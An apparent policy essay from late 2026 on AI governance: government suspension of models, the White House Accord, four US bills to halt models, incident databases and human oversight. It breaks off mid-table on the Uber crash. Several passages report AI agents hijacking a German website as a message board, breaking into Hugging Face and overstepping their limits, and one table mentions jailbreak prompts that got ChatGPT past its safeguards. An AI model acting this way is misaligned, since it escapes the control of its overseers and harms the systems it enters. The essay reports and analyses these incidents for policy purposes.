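In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend its latest models, which Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, identify as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Meanwhile, the White House reportedly urged OpenAI to restrict its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations.

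The suspension shows how quickly a determined government can act under an old law, but it lacked most of what Bovens would require of a forum. No statute set out what the department had to find before acting, or what Anthropic had to show before resuming. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rule-making.

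The administration was already working on a voluntary alternative. An executive order that June called for standards for new models, and by 27 July the White House had sent developers a draft. Bloomberg reported that officials were also considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which the SEC supervises. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face while this work was under way.

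### The White House Accord

On 14 September Trump dismissed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Fifteen days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

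The Accord consists mostly of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, the Accord allows for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

The accord had no timetable at first. On 3 December US officials met representatives of the signatories and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

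These dates are much earlier than any that Congress could impose. If the companies meet them, outsiders will be auditing six major companies within months of the summer's incidents. But each company hires its own auditor, and the Accord has no legal penalties. Even a binding rule did not reveal the weakness of Knight Capital's controls before its router failed.

### The investigations of 2026

On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a separate inquiry into the attack in September. Several states sued OpenAI to stop it from testing advanced models.

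Part of the problem for all of them was finding out what had happened. On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes the Reuters report as saying that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". METR had to negotiate its questions with OpenAI, but a committee with subpoena power would not have to.

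Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026 and will control its committees from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect the committees' investigations to include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A new cross-party caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members, also plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and report to Congress.

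### Australia, Britain and China

Australia's government learned about the risk from a Royal Commission into its own Robodebt scheme. The commission reported in 2023, and the government accepted its recommendations, at least in principle. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they let computers make or substantially help to make. The government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, but dropped them in December 2025 and chose to rely mainly on existing law.

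Britain hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley, and the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no bill to introduce them. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Meanwhile, a 2025 act has loosened Britain's version of Article 22 of the GDPR, allowing organisations to automate most significant decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

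China regulated AI products earlier than most Western countries. Since 2022 its rules on recommendation algorithms have let users switch off personalised results, and it later required security assessments for many chatbots. Rules on AI services that imitate people took effect on 15 July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable customised humanlike agents before then. These rules make companies accountable to the state but include much less on the state's accountability for its own AI systems.

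China and the United States have also reached some agreement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack if someone has already worked out whose agent it is, which took about a week in Hugging Face's case.

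### Four bills that would let the government stop a model

At least four bills in Congress would give federal officials explicit power to stop an AI model. They differ on which official would hold that power and what the official would have to show to use it.

| Bill | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Would stronger state laws survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Not in three areas as introduced; yes in the November revision |
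| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger before release, or a serious and immediate danger | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer has no approval to release the model | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident outside testing | Its sponsor opposes a federal ceiling on state rules |

#### The FRONTIER Act

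Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than US$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping somebody make a weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". The bill would therefore make unsupervised action part of a legal definition. California's earlier SB 53 contains very similar wording, so the wording was not a response to the attack on Hugging Face.

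The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how a halt would work. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days and, after a written finding, a final order for up to 90 days. Renewing the final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Anthropic had no such procedure under the June suspension. Orders could also cover internal use, so they would apply to a model like the one OpenAI was testing.

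Licensed outside assessors would examine the largest developers and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model brings benefits worth *B* with probability *p*, and causes a catastrophe costing *H* with probability *q*, a literal reading of this test is

*pB* > *qH*.

A model certain to bring US$100 billion in benefits would pass the test even with a 1% chance of causing US$5 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only US$50 billion. The test also doesn't measure who gains and who loses. The company and its customers would get most of the benefits, while the damage could fall on people who never used the model.

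#### The SAFE AI Act

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs said the act would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the bill stronger than FRONTIER and MONITOR in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

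Most of this would start 18 months after the bill became law, although the emergency power would begin almost at once. A developer that needs about 120 days for each generation of models could produce four more generations before the main rules applied.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer would need a licence before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could therefore stop a release by withholding approval, whereas under FRONTIER the Secretary has to show that a catastrophe is imminent. This makes MONITOR much easier to enforce, but also more open to the complaint about delay, since an overworked regulator could hold up a safe model by not reviewing its application in time.

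#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to US$20 million a day.

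The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned the company at least US$500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

In September, Obernolte hoped that Congress could vote on a combined package in December, but none of its parts had yet reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

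### What was in force in early December 2026

Most of the strongest measures were still proposals.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act: banned practices and duties for general-purpose models | In force |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Law, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from 1 January 2027 |
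| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in spring 2026 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with first deadline on 31 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER, SAFE AI, MONITOR and AI Kill Switch bills | Proposed |
| A British law on frontier models | Promised in 2024, with no bill |

The US government can therefore still stop a model with the export controls and private pressure it used in June, but it has no law written for that purpose.

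### What moved governments

Incidents are the obvious explanation for why governments acknowledged the risk in 2026. On the day the Kill Switch bill appeared, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that it was a response to the Hugging Face attack. In September two members of the House cited the attack when they announced a bill to set standards for tracking and controlling AI agents, and Beyer mentioned "recent AI incidents" when he published the SAFE AI outline.

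But much of the change came too early for July's incidents to have caused it. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory safety evaluation for advanced models in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that by early June 2026 Illinois had passed its bill, the White House had issued an order on AI security, and Obernolte and Trahan had published the draft that FRONTIER was based on. The government also suspended Anthropic's models in June. FRONTIER's text is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI's disclosure, which is too soon for a licensing system to have been drafted in response.

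The incidents did not make Congress hurry either. Six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Senate was still on summer recess. The House had one working week in mid-September before its members left to campaign, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI legislation could not be rushed. The incidents gave legislators examples and probably brought in new sponsors, but did not lead to a law.

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal harmed hundreds of thousands of people over several years, and governments acted after courts and inquiries had established who was at fault. The attack on Hugging Face led to several bills within days, but there has been no comparable finding of fault.

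#### Experts

Experts' warnings explain governments' first steps better than their later ones. The May 2023 statement on extinction came five months before Biden's order and the Bletchley summit. But the warnings continued through 2025, while the United States and Europe were retreating, so warnings alone cannot have been enough to sustain government action.

Employees of AI companies had more influence on what the bills of 2026 contain. More than 1,300 of them had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July. One bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a direct response to the letter. The SAFE AI Act goes further and would limit the speed of progress. Neither idea featured much in the state laws of 2025, which were mainly about publishing safety policies and reporting incidents.

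#### Voters

In an exit poll from the midterms, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined the two subjects, the figure may include people who were voting about data centres and had no opinion on whether the Commerce Department should be able to halt a model. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, which people oppose for reasons such as electricity bills, water and noise.

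The election does coincide with one clear change. As introduced in July, FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing their own duties on developers in three areas. On 19 November, 16 days after the vote, Trahan released a version that lets stronger state laws stand. Yet she had been under pressure since June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an advocacy group had launched advertisements against her in her state, Massachusetts. The election may have mattered mostly because it gave her party the House, so she had less need of support from Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

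It did not give Democrats the power to legislate alone. They will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. For that they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

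Pressure from voters does not explain the earlier changes well. The Senate's 99–1 vote came 16 months before the midterms, and Biden's order came a year before a presidential election in which AI was a minor issue.

#### Rivalry

Rivalry with China was a reason for the retreat of 2025, but it persisted in 2026 as policy moved back towards control, so it cannot explain why policy changed when it did. It may explain the means governments chose. The US government acted against Anthropic on national security grounds, using a tool meant to keep technology from other countries, and it was willing to discuss AI incidents with China before it had a domestic law on reporting them.

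#### Company lobbying

Companies' influence is clearest in the measures governments rejected or removed. Developers opposed California's SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it, and New York replaced a ban on releasing dangerous models with a law closer to one Anthropic already supported. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about US$600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

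But the industry also lost in the Senate in 2025 and in Connecticut in 2026, where the governor signed a broad AI law after the trade group had asked him to veto it. Its representatives now argue more mildly. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the trade group's head, Matt Schruers, said at a debate on 1 December that overriding state laws was not an end in itself and that companies wanted one harmonised national standard. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, was on the same panel and plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

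In September 2026 some companies lobbied for rules. Amodei and Altman offered to admit outside evaluators, and 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed an Accord that includes outside auditors. Trump had just rejected their warnings, so the timing suggests that the lobbying may have influenced him. The weakness of the Accord fits this explanation, since its terms are close to what two of its signatories had already volunteered.

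Concern seems to have returned because models became capable enough to worry security officials before the public incidents began. The June suspension and the early federal drafts fit this explanation, as does the FTC inquiry if Axios reported its timing correctly. The incidents then made the danger easier to explain, and the election changed who could set the agenda in Congress. This explanation is uncertain because the government has published little about why it suspended Anthropic's models.

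Concern returned quickly and could fade again soon. How long a rule lasts has depended partly on its legal form. Trump cancelled Biden's order with a signature. The EU needed about eight months to change its AI Act, and it postponed the high-risk duties rather than repealing them. The White House Accord has less legal force than Biden's order had, since a company can stop complying even if no president cancels it.

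## What the incident records show

The bills and pauses of 2026 followed a handful of well-known incidents. These incidents show that AI systems can cause serious harm, but not how often this happens, in which sectors, or whether it usually happens because nobody supervised the system or because nobody had to answer for it. Most research on these questions uses three public databases, all of which depend heavily on what journalists choose to report.

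### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit whose editors index press reports and other documents. According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), the database includes near misses as well as actual harm, and a single entry may combine several events that the press covered as one story. Editors also compile the AIAAIC repository, whose initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", a wider scope than AI systems that have caused harm. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports into events and covers hazards as well as incidents.

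Allmendinger and colleagues combined all three for their study of what companies tell investors. They removed OECD events in which no harm occurred or AI played no part, then merged records of the same event. They counted a continuing episode and any later lawsuits and investigations as one incident. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and 6 September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the two edited databases and 6,129 only from the OECD's monitor. When it was unclear whether two records described the same event, the researchers counted them separately, so the total probably includes some duplicates.

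The databases differ even more on a single subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,331 incidents involving people under 18. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. The problem would look about one twenty-fourth as large to someone who relied on the AI Incident Database as to someone who relied on the OECD's monitor.

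The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. Under these counting rules, a chatbot that insults one student counts as one incident, and so does a scheme like Robodebt, which wrongly claimed money from about 433,000 people.

None of these studies publishes a count of incidents by sector. Allmendinger and colleagues assigned each incident to one or two of 47 sectors, such as health care or law enforcement, but their paper gives no totals. The nearest substitute is a set of counts by subject, which can't be added together because they overlap and follow different rules.

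| Subject | Recorded incidents | Records searched |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI for fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks or other deliberate harm | 3,828 | All three databases, 2016 to September 2026 |
| Unsafe or unreliable behaviour by the AI system itself | About 1,170 | All three databases, 2016 to September 2026 |
| Harm, or a credible risk of it, to children | 1,331 | All three databases |
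| Fake sexual images of people who had not consented | Dozens | AI Incident Database, to 2025 |
| Accidents in cars with driver-assistance technology | Dozens | AI Incident Database, to 2025 |
| Wrongful arrests after a faulty facial recognition match | At least 11 | AI Incident Database, to 2025 |

The table does not cover benefits, hiring or insurance, and a count from press reports would probably be far too low in these areas anyway. When a benefit payment is wrongly stopped, for example, the letter goes to one household, and few such letters reach a journalist.

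### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The records show a steep rise. Among the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with a listed company's filings, 790 date from the seven years to the end of 2022 and 1,111 from the period since, an increase from about 28 a quarter to about 75.

The number of recorded incidents, *N*, depends on three things: how many times people use AI systems (*U*), how often a use causes harm (*r*), and the chance that a harmful event reaches a database (*s*):

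*N* = *U* × *r* × *s*.

Suppose people use a type of program 10 million times in a year, it harms somebody once in 100,000 uses, and the databases include a tenth of the cases. That makes 100 harmful events and ten records. The next year, use triples, the rate of harm per use halves, and the press reports twice the share of cases. There are now 150 harmful events and 30 records, so the number of records has tripled while the number of harmful events has grown by half.

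Both use and press attention have probably grown since ChatGPT's release, but nobody has measured either well enough to work out *r*. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database overrepresents incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate. Allmendinger and colleagues add that large, English-speaking companies get more coverage than others. Some harms, such as those to pupils who rely too much on chatbots, never become incidents.

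The latest figures are also incomplete, because incidents take time to surface. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and when it was recorded, the gap was typically 117 days, and in a quarter of cases it was at least 485 days. Some of the harm that began in 2025 will therefore not enter the databases until 2027.

### Six ways an AI system leads to harm

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the AI Incident Database to study how harm comes about. She examined more than 200 incidents and identified six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional.

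| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm by design: somebody builds the system to do harm | Apps that turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes |
| Misuse: a user turns a system to a harmful purpose its developer did not intend | Users of the forum 4chan made a voice program imitate celebrities saying hateful things |
| Attack: somebody exploits a weakness in the system | Users found prompts that got ChatGPT past its safeguards and made it explain how to commit crimes |
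| AI failure: the system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | A program in Arkansas miscalculated home care for more than 19% of the disabled people in a state scheme |
| Failure of human oversight: the people checking the system do not correct it | Voice recognition flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still ruled more than half of those invalid |
| Integration harm: the system works, but does damage where it is used | Scheduling software at Starbucks matched shifts to expected custom and left staff with unpredictable hours and pay |

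She then applied the six to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, or 44.5%. Given the sample size, the share in the whole database could be anywhere from about 38% to 51%. In another 48 incidents, the available information did not show whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one.

Allmendinger and colleagues seem to have found nearly the opposite. They classed 43% of their incidents as deliberate misuse and only 13% as failures of the system's own safety. Much of the difference comes from definitions, because Hoffmann counts biased and false output as AI failures, while Allmendinger and colleagues put them in separate categories. The choice of records also matters a great deal. Allmendinger and colleagues drew most of their incidents from the OECD's monitor, and among the incidents they could match to a listed company's filings,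 misuse falls to 8% and safety failures rise to 30%.

Hoffmann concludes that harm has so far depended only weakly on how capable a model is, because many of the systems involved did a single, simple job. That supports people who worry more about decisions nobody answers for than about powerful agents. In Arkansas, complaints continued, but neither the agency nor the company that supplied the program found the error until a lawsuit made them inspect it. The records are much weaker evidence against worrying about powerful agents, because most entries predate agents that could break into a company, and an attack by 700 agents counts the same as any other entry.

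#### Supervision and accountability in the records

None of the totals so far separates supervised systems from unsupervised ones. Allmendinger and colleagues did code for this, using the OECD's four levels of human control. Under their codebook, the level depends on who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. The victim never counts as the human in the loop, and an organisation counts only if a person reviewed each case. The paper gives no results by level, but the researchers have released the labels in their dataset.

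A fraudster who makes a deepfake fully controls the tool, so the incident is classed under the codebook at the level with the most human involvement, even though supervising the software would not stop the fraud. Misuse accounts for 43% of all incidents, so counting every record would make human control look more dangerous than it is.

In 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases (45%), the records name no organisation that built or used the system, so the victims may not know whom to complain to.

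Assigning each incident a single cause can also hide missing supervision. Jiao and colleagues describe a case in which a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded. Because the researchers allowed only one main failure per incident, they coded this one as a failure of reliability and mentioned the missing check only in their notes.

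Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents and found that harm occurred more often alongside misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment than alongside defects in the model. The researchers treat this finding as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Accountability is even harder to see in these records because it mainly limits how long an error lasts. The codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues records when the harm began, but not when it ended or how many people it affected. So even perfectly accurate labels would not provide the figures needed for the table of household-months in the benefits office example.

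### A study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out whether organisations were monitoring their systems. It started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 onwards that concerned the governance of systems in use. It excluded malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes.

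Software then searched the press reports and the database's fields for signs that the organisation had met nine provisions. The provisions came from the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Discovery by the organisation's own monitoring | 24 incidents (5.0%) |
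| Monitoring after deployment, as in the AI Act | No evidence in 77.1% |
| An official report of a serious incident, as in the AI Act | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents where they thought it applied |
| Continuous monitoring, as in the NIST guide | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | Evidence in 57.5% |
| Structures that make somebody accountable | Absent in 91.5% |
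| Compliance with the GDPR | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 incidents |
| Failure under two or more of the three sets of rules | 47 incidents (9.8%) |

Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the other 456 incidents. This fits the earlier cases, in which tribunals, reporters or the victim of a break-in often noticed the problem before the responsible organisation acted. The 57.5% is more encouraging because it means many organisations eventually withdrew a faulty system, though Mumtaz and colleagues note that they mostly did so after the harm and under outside pressure.

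The paper's main claim is that monitoring goes with compliance. Organisations at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring provision in 87.5% of cases when they had found the problem themselves, compared with 5.3% when outsiders had found it. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that this may not be cause and effect. A more basic problem is that they used the way an incident came to light, along with monitoring keywords, to decide whether an organisation had monitored its system. An organisation that discovered its own fault therefore counted by definition as having monitored its system, which explains much of the gap.

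The keywords are also unreliable because a newspaper article about a faulty program seldom mentions whether the company had a monitoring team. If 60% of the organisations monitored their systems and 15% of the articles about them mentioned it, a search would find evidence of monitoring in 9% of incidents, which is about what the study found. The lack of evidence in the press is therefore only weak evidence that organisations did not monitor their systems. The figure for impact assessments, which the GDPR requires before risky uses of personal data, is even less reliable. Mumtaz and colleagues report that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of an impact assessment, but their list of indicators includes none for impact assessments.

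Only 24 cases were detected internally, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 69% to 96% instead of 87.5%, though even 69% is far above 5.3%. A bigger problem is that these 24 cases are unusual. An organisation that catches its own mistake can often correct it before anyone outside hears of it, so the best-supervised systems rarely appear in the database. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this, and it means that the 5% understates how often monitoring works.

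The study also measures companies against duties they did not yet have. The AI Act's provisions on monitoring and incident reports are among the duties for high-risk systems that have been postponed, but the researchers applied the monitoring provision to all 480 incidents, whatever the system's legal category. "Non-compliant" in their tables therefore means that the public record shows no sign of a measure the Act will later require for some systems, not that a company broke the law.

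Even if every label were right, the 77.1% could not show that missing supervision causes harm, because nobody knows how many systems run without monitoring and cause no incident. Let *p* be the share of incidents that involve unmonitored systems, and *u* the share of all use that is unmonitored. An unmonitored use is then

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*u* / (1 − *u*)]

times as likely to end in a recorded incident as a monitored one. Take *p* as 77.1% and assume that the remaining systems had monitoring. If half of all use is unmonitored, unmonitored systems are about 3.4 times as risky. If 77.1% of use is unmonitored, monitoring makes no difference. If the figure is 90%, unmonitored systems look safer, at about 0.4 times the risk. The study is consistent with all three.

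### Two research communities

Researchers who study present harms and those who worry about losing control of AI systems could help each other fill these gaps, but they seldom discuss each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, published up to July 2025. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no conference of its own, so those papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

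A language model scored each ethics or safety paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Most papers (95.4%) did neither to any real extent. Among the other 163 papers, 72 presented both fields' concerns without discussing how they conflict, 59 tried to connect them on a shared problem, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

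The 95.4% figure exaggerates the hostility. A paper on bias in loan decisions may have no reason to discuss agents that escape from a test, but the scoring still counts it as disengaged. The scores are also uncertain. On a subset of papers, agreement between the researchers and the model was initially modest (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the final figures don't come from independent readings.

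The two fields share more problems than the lack of discussion suggests. Both study systems whose workings nobody can explain, tests that misrepresent what a system can do, malicious use, and weak governance. On governance, ethics researchers mostly want to establish who is liable and hold them accountable, while safety researchers want systems to stay reliable throughout their use. Concern about people who cannot challenge an automated decision appears almost only in the ethics papers, and methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning appear only in the safety papers.

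To use the benefits office example, one field has concentrated on how long an error lasts and the other on how far it spreads. That comparison, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not draw, suggests why researchers in the two fields can recommend different remedies for the same incident. The attack on Hugging Face called for both kinds of expertise because the agents overstepped their limits and Hugging Face could not find out whose they were.

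### Data that could settle the dispute

Hoffmann wants governments to require incident reports that include details outsiders rarely obtain about the system involved. Reports would be more useful if they also stated whether a person could have stopped the system, who noticed the fault, how many people it affected, and when the harm began and ended. Researchers could use the number of people affected and the dates to measure spread and duration separately, and so tell a failure of supervision from a failure of accountability.

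Publishing the reports might itself reduce harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also note that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

Reports would still need a denominator, like the mileage that Waymo publishes alongside its crash data. A benefits office could report how many decisions its program makes, and a developer could report how many tasks its agents attempt, both broken down by level of supervision. Tasks vary much more than miles do, so any comparison would have to group them by what the agent could damage.

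Compulsory reports could also make careful organisations look bad. If one office checks its files closely and reports 20 errors while another hardly looks and reports two, the second will seem safer. Random audits avoid this, because the auditor decides how closely to check. In the benefits office, an auditor who rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and found 20 mistakes would know that the error rate was probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. Checking 1,000 clerks' decisions in the same way would show whether the program made more mistakes than the clerks it replaced.

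## Whether human oversight prevents the harm

Audits find errors after a system has made them. Most laws and company policies try to catch them sooner by adding a person who reviews the system's decisions or can stop it. The EU AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, and the Royal Commission blamed part of Robodebt's harm on the removal of human checks. A person can notice things that a program misses, but how often they do depends on what they know, how much time they have and what happens to them if they object.

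### What a reviewer needs

Ghanem lists conditions a reviewer needs to be of any use and gives a test for each. The first four rows below apply some of them to a clerk who checks stopped payments in the benefits office. The fifth row concerns incentives, which matter in several real cases.

| The clerk needs | What the office must do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Allow longer for each file than a careful check takes | Compare the typical review time with the time a competent clerk needs |
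| Information | Show the evidence for the stop and how certain the program is | Look for gaps in a sample of past decisions |
| Skill | Have the clerk regularly decide files without the program | Plant errors and count how many the clerk finds unaided |
| Authority | Let the clerk halt the program | Rehearse a halt and time it |
| A reason to disagree | Make sure a justified objection doesn't hurt the clerk | Compare how often the clerk overrules the program with how often it is wrong |

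The last test is easy to run. If a tenth of the program's stops are wrong and a clerk has approved all of the last 1,000, the clerk is not really reviewing them.

Hoffmann describes a case in which doctors had the authority to disagree with a risk score but good reasons not to. NarxCare, a program used in American health care, scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform a doctor's decision. But many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licence therefore follow the score, and some patients in severe pain go without medicine they need.

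A second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Voice recognition flagged 97% of recordings from the English test, and two members of staff had to agree before the testing company ruled a test invalid. They still rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas as a result. Hoffmann suggests that the software's flags anchored their judgement. She adds that such biases are hard to detect in individual decisions, and that nobody analysed the decisions as a whole.

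### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine is difficult. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, including responding when the machine fails. An operator who no longer does the task loses the skill to take over. If the designers chose a computer because it weighs more information faster than a person can, the operator also can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

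Some recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than the AI may explain part of the fall.

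People also tend to watch a machine too little when it usually works. Psychologists call this *automation complacency* and distinguish it from automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output too readily. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which Ghanem summarises, found both problems in experts as well as novices, and training and instructions did not get rid of them. The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, but knowing about the bias does not remove it.

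### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's software, was driving itself at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

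| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
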